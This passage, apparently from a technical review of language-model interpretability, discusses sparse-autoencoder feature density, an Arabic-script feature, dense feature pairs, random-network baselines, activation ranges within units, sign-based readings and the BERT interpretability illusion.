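A feature's density, the fraction of tokens on which it is active, is useful for comparing many features. Bricken and colleagues plotted histograms that count features by density on a logarithmic scale. Many of these histograms had two peaks. In one, the peaks were near one token in 10 million and one in 100,000. Almost none of the features in the lower-density cluster made sense, but almost all the others did. In the main autoencoder, 168 of the 4,096 features were inactive on all of 100 million test examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one in a million.

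### The Arabic script feature

For the same study, Chris Olah developed histograms of feature activity that split each bar by whether the text fits the feature's proposed meaning. One of the features seemed to respond to Arabic script, which a program can recognise from its characters. For each token, the researchers estimated how much more likely the text was in Arabic script than in the data as a whole, and coloured the histogram by that score:

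| Tokens | Share in Arabic script |
|---|---|
| All training tokens | 0.13% |
| Feature barely active | 25% |
| Feature active at any level | 81% |
| Activation above 5 | 98% |

Almost all the tokens in the upper range are Arabic. In the lowest range only a quarter are, but Arabic is still about 190 times as common there as in the whole data set, so weak activity is also evidence of Arabic. Bricken and colleagues suggest that features may be less consistent at low activations because the autoencoder has learned a direction slightly different from the ideal one. They also weighted the histogram by activation, because a feature's effect on this model's output grows roughly in proportion to its activation. Most of the weighted total came from Arabic text.

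The table shows how often the text is Arabic when the feature is active, so it doesn't show how many Arabic tokens the feature misses. The feature misses some, such as the prefix "al-" ("the"), where another feature is active instead. Arabic makes up 0.13 percent of all tokens and 81 percent of those on which the feature is active, so the feature can be active on at most 0.16 percent of all tokens.

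No single unit responds as specifically to Arabic as the feature does. The unit whose activity correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic makes up only a small part of its histogram. The feature also affects the model's predictions as expected, since removing it made Arabic tokens less likely in Arabic text.

The colours can mislead if the rule that assigns them is inaccurate. For a feature that responds to DNA sequences, the rule accepted only strings of the letters A, T, C and G. The low range of the histogram seemed to contain many mistakes, but in a sample of tokens where the rule and the feature disagreed, the feature was right in all but two cases. For example, it was active in sequences with spaces, which the rule rejected. An analyst should therefore read some of the apparent errors before concluding that a feature has a second meaning.

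### Features that are active on many tokens

Some features in sparse autoencoders are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens. Researchers suspected that these features were by-products of training the autoencoder. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B, counting a feature as dense if it was active on more than a tenth of tokens. They removed all the dense features' directions from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned very few dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, the new autoencoder learned dense features again. The language model itself therefore contains activity that is seldom zero.

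Many dense features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues scored pairs of features by multiplying the similarity of their detecting weights by the similarity of their output directions. Each similarity is −1 for exact opposites, so two nearly opposite features score close to 1. Most features active on more than 30 percent of tokens had a partner with a score above 0.9.

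A sparse autoencoder cannot produce negative activations, so it needs a pair of features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Plotting one feature at a time can therefore mislead, because each plot shows half the distribution and puts the other half at zero. Subtracting one feature's activation from the other's shows both halves on a single axis, provided the two have similar scales. In one case, a pair's combined activity closely followed the model's uncertainty about the next token, which neither feature would show in full.

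Other dense features track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, or make next tokens that start with a particular letter more likely. Sun and colleagues explain less than half of the dense features and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

A few pairs seem to change meaning from text to text. One pair switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and between health care and a press conference in another. The researchers pushed the model towards one side of a pair and asked a second language model which side the new text resembled. For the 11 pairs with the best results, the second model's answer was undecided in 2 to 5 percent of cases when it was given examples from the same text, and in 53 to 80 percent when the examples came from other texts. A histogram coloured by one fixed topic would make such a feature look meaningless.

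### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Researchers have compared learned features with those from random networks, a comparison that seems to be missing for the Alberta group's bands. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each of their model's weight matrices and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of the autoencoder's features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "nature", and the researchers could not make sense of most of the others.

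Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights in its matrix, which kept the weights about as large as before. In a control version they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random code every time it occurred, so the model could not recognise it.

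They had a language model write an explanation for each of 100 features per autoencoder. The model then read texts with some tokens marked and judged whether the marks were in the right places for that feature. In the largest Pythia model, features from the trained and random networks scored similarly, while the control was close to chance. Random networks did worse in the smallest models, which fits the clear difference Bricken and colleagues saw in their small model.

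The control suggests where the high scores come from. A random network still gives the same token the same code each time, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for that token. Heap and colleagues checked this by calculating how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples. H is zero if all the activity falls on one token. It tended to be lower in random networks than in trained ones, and in trained networks it rose from layer to layer.

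A split histogram for the feature "nature" could have the right token at every level of activity without showing anything the network had learned, because a random network could produce the same histogram. The Arabic feature is harder to explain this way because it responds to many different tokens, though these share a small set of characters.

### Ranges of activity within one unit

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, returned to the units of the language model and asked whether different parts of one unit's scale have different meanings. They recorded units in BERT, GPT-2, Llama and a smaller version of BERT on labelled texts, such as news stories about world events, sport, business or technology, and drew a density curve for each label. The curves were roughly bell-shaped, and in the most strongly active units they had different centres. They assigned each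 label the range

μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activations for texts with that label.

Unlike the Alberta group's bands, these ranges start from labels instead of gaps, so they can overlap. The size of the overlap is easy to calculate for two equally common labels with normal curves of the same width:

| Distance between the means | Second label's activations inside the first label's range | Lowest point between the peaks of the combined curve |
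|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 93% | Only one peak |
| 2σ | 69% | Only one peak |
| 3σ | 31% | 64% of peak height |
| 4σ | 7% | 27% of peak height |
| 5σ | 0.6% | 9% of peak height |

If the mean activations for two labels were 2σ apart, a jittered plot without labels would show one column with no separate bands, and an activation in the middle could belong to either label. Examples from one Llama unit show this kind of gradual change. News stories near the middle of its technology range were about computer chips, those near the top mixed technology with business, and those near the bottom included one about marathon running.

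Haider and colleagues support the bell shape with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between the observed cumulative curve and a normal one. They accept gaps of up to 0.1, and more than 90 percent of units pass on every data set. But two equal groups 4σ apart produce a gap of only about 0.099, so the test can't rule out smaller, fairly distinct bands within a label.

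To find out whether the ranges matter, the researchers tried to make each model fail on one label without harming the others. They either set selected units to zero for every text or did so only when an activation fell within the label's range. They selected half of the units in GPT-2 and 30 percent in Llama. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points:

| Model and texts | Whole units: target label | Whole units: other labels | Ranges only: target label | Ranges only: other labels |
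|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 15.5 | 84.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | 81.0 | 15.4 | 78.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 66.0 | 93.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia topics | 99.2 | 91.2 | 98.6 | 66.3 |

Intervening on ranges did less harm in every row, but in Llama, accuracy on the other labels still fell by about half or more. Part of the advantage may come from changing fewer activations. Setting the same number of activations to zero at random would show how much.

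An even simpler reading uses only the sign of each number in a model's hidden state, the list of values that one layer passes to the next. Nalagatla, in *Bag of Dims*, a single-author paper from Amazon Web Services, argues that the sign carries the content and the size carries the confidence. Nalagatla ran every token in the vocabulary through four language models on its own, and tested 175 categories, such as animals, with 50 example tokens each. The score for one position in the list, or dimension, was

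(1 + |p − q|) / 2

where p is the share of the category's tokens with a positive value and q is the share of all other tokens with one. The best dimension for each category averaged between 0.77 and 0.84, depending on the model. A score of 0.80 could mean that 80 percent of animal tokens are positive and 20 percent of the others are. In a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens, that would be 40 of the 50 animals and almost 50,000 other tokens.

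Some of that score also comes from picking the best of thousands of dimensions, because the best dimension for even a random set of 50 tokens can score above 0.6. Combining the signs of many dimensions raised the average to between 0.975 and 0.993. The categories are much clearer in the combination than in any one dimension, as with the coarse coding in the kinship network.

### The interpretability illusion

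All these readings also depend on which texts the researchers choose. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) recorded the last layer of BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections and looked at the ten sentences in each that activated a unit most strongly. The apparent meaning of unit 221 changed with the collection. In questions from the website Quora, it seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking out objects such as a document or a business card.

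The group then examined 25 randomly chosen units. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences, and both found a pattern in 80 percent of the units' sets, compared with 14 percent of randomly drawn sets. But each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random weighted sums of the units' activations gave patterns about as often as single units did, at 82 percent.

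Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to resemble each other, whatever the direction means. The four collections also occupy different regions, so each has its own group of similar sentences at the far end. A third cause was that some annotators found patterns much more readily than others.

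A jittered plot of the Quora questions alone would not have revealed the problem, because it would omit the other sentences. Pooling the collections doesn't necessarily help either. The top-ten activations of two collections overlapped in only 38 percent of comparisons, and in the rest, a pooled top ten would come entirely from one collection. Plotting each collection as a separate strip on the same axis would show these differences, especially with examples from several activation ranges.

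The study also found some patterns that did hold across collections. The researchers divided each unit's activations into fifths and checked whether the frequency of a given token rose or fell steadily from the lowest fifth to the highest. Within a single collection, this happened in 23 to 30 percent of cases, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. It happened in all four collections in 1.9 percent of cases, which is also far more often than expected by chance.

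Later work has found both units whose meaning changes with the text and units that keep their meaning on new data. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) repeats the warning that a unit can appear to represent unrelated concepts in different data sets. The pairs that Sun and colleagues describe change meaning even between texts in the same collection. Dravid and colleagues, however, report a unit in Pythia-6.9B that kept its meaning on new data, responding to the programming language JavaScript in a large mixed collection of text. It is one of their "Rosetta Neurons", units whose activity closely matches that of a unit in an independently trained model.

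They used this unit to search a separate collection of code in several languages, selecting the highest-scoring functions until they had as much code as the collection's JavaScript section. The selection matched that section with an F1 score of 0.98. The F1 score combines the share of selected code that is JavaScript with the share of JavaScript that was selected. A unit without a match in another model also seemed to respond to JavaScript in the original text, but it did poorly on the new collection, with an F1 score of 0.09 compared with 0.06 for a random selection.

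The successful unit did far better than the hidden units in AlexNet, but its test was easier in that each score covered a whole JavaScript function. The functions average about 275 tokens, so a function's score can be reliable even if the activations for single tokens overlap. The second collection contained only code, so the test doesn't show how the unit responds to other kinds of text.

Dravid and colleagues also found that matched units are a minority whose share shrinks as models grow. Their number grows roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many matched ones, so their share falls by about 60 percent. As image models grew, their matched units more often seemed to have a single meaning, while their other units less often did. But a language model that can read images made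 these judgments from only the 20 images that activated each unit most strongly, so the trend may not hold for weaker activations.
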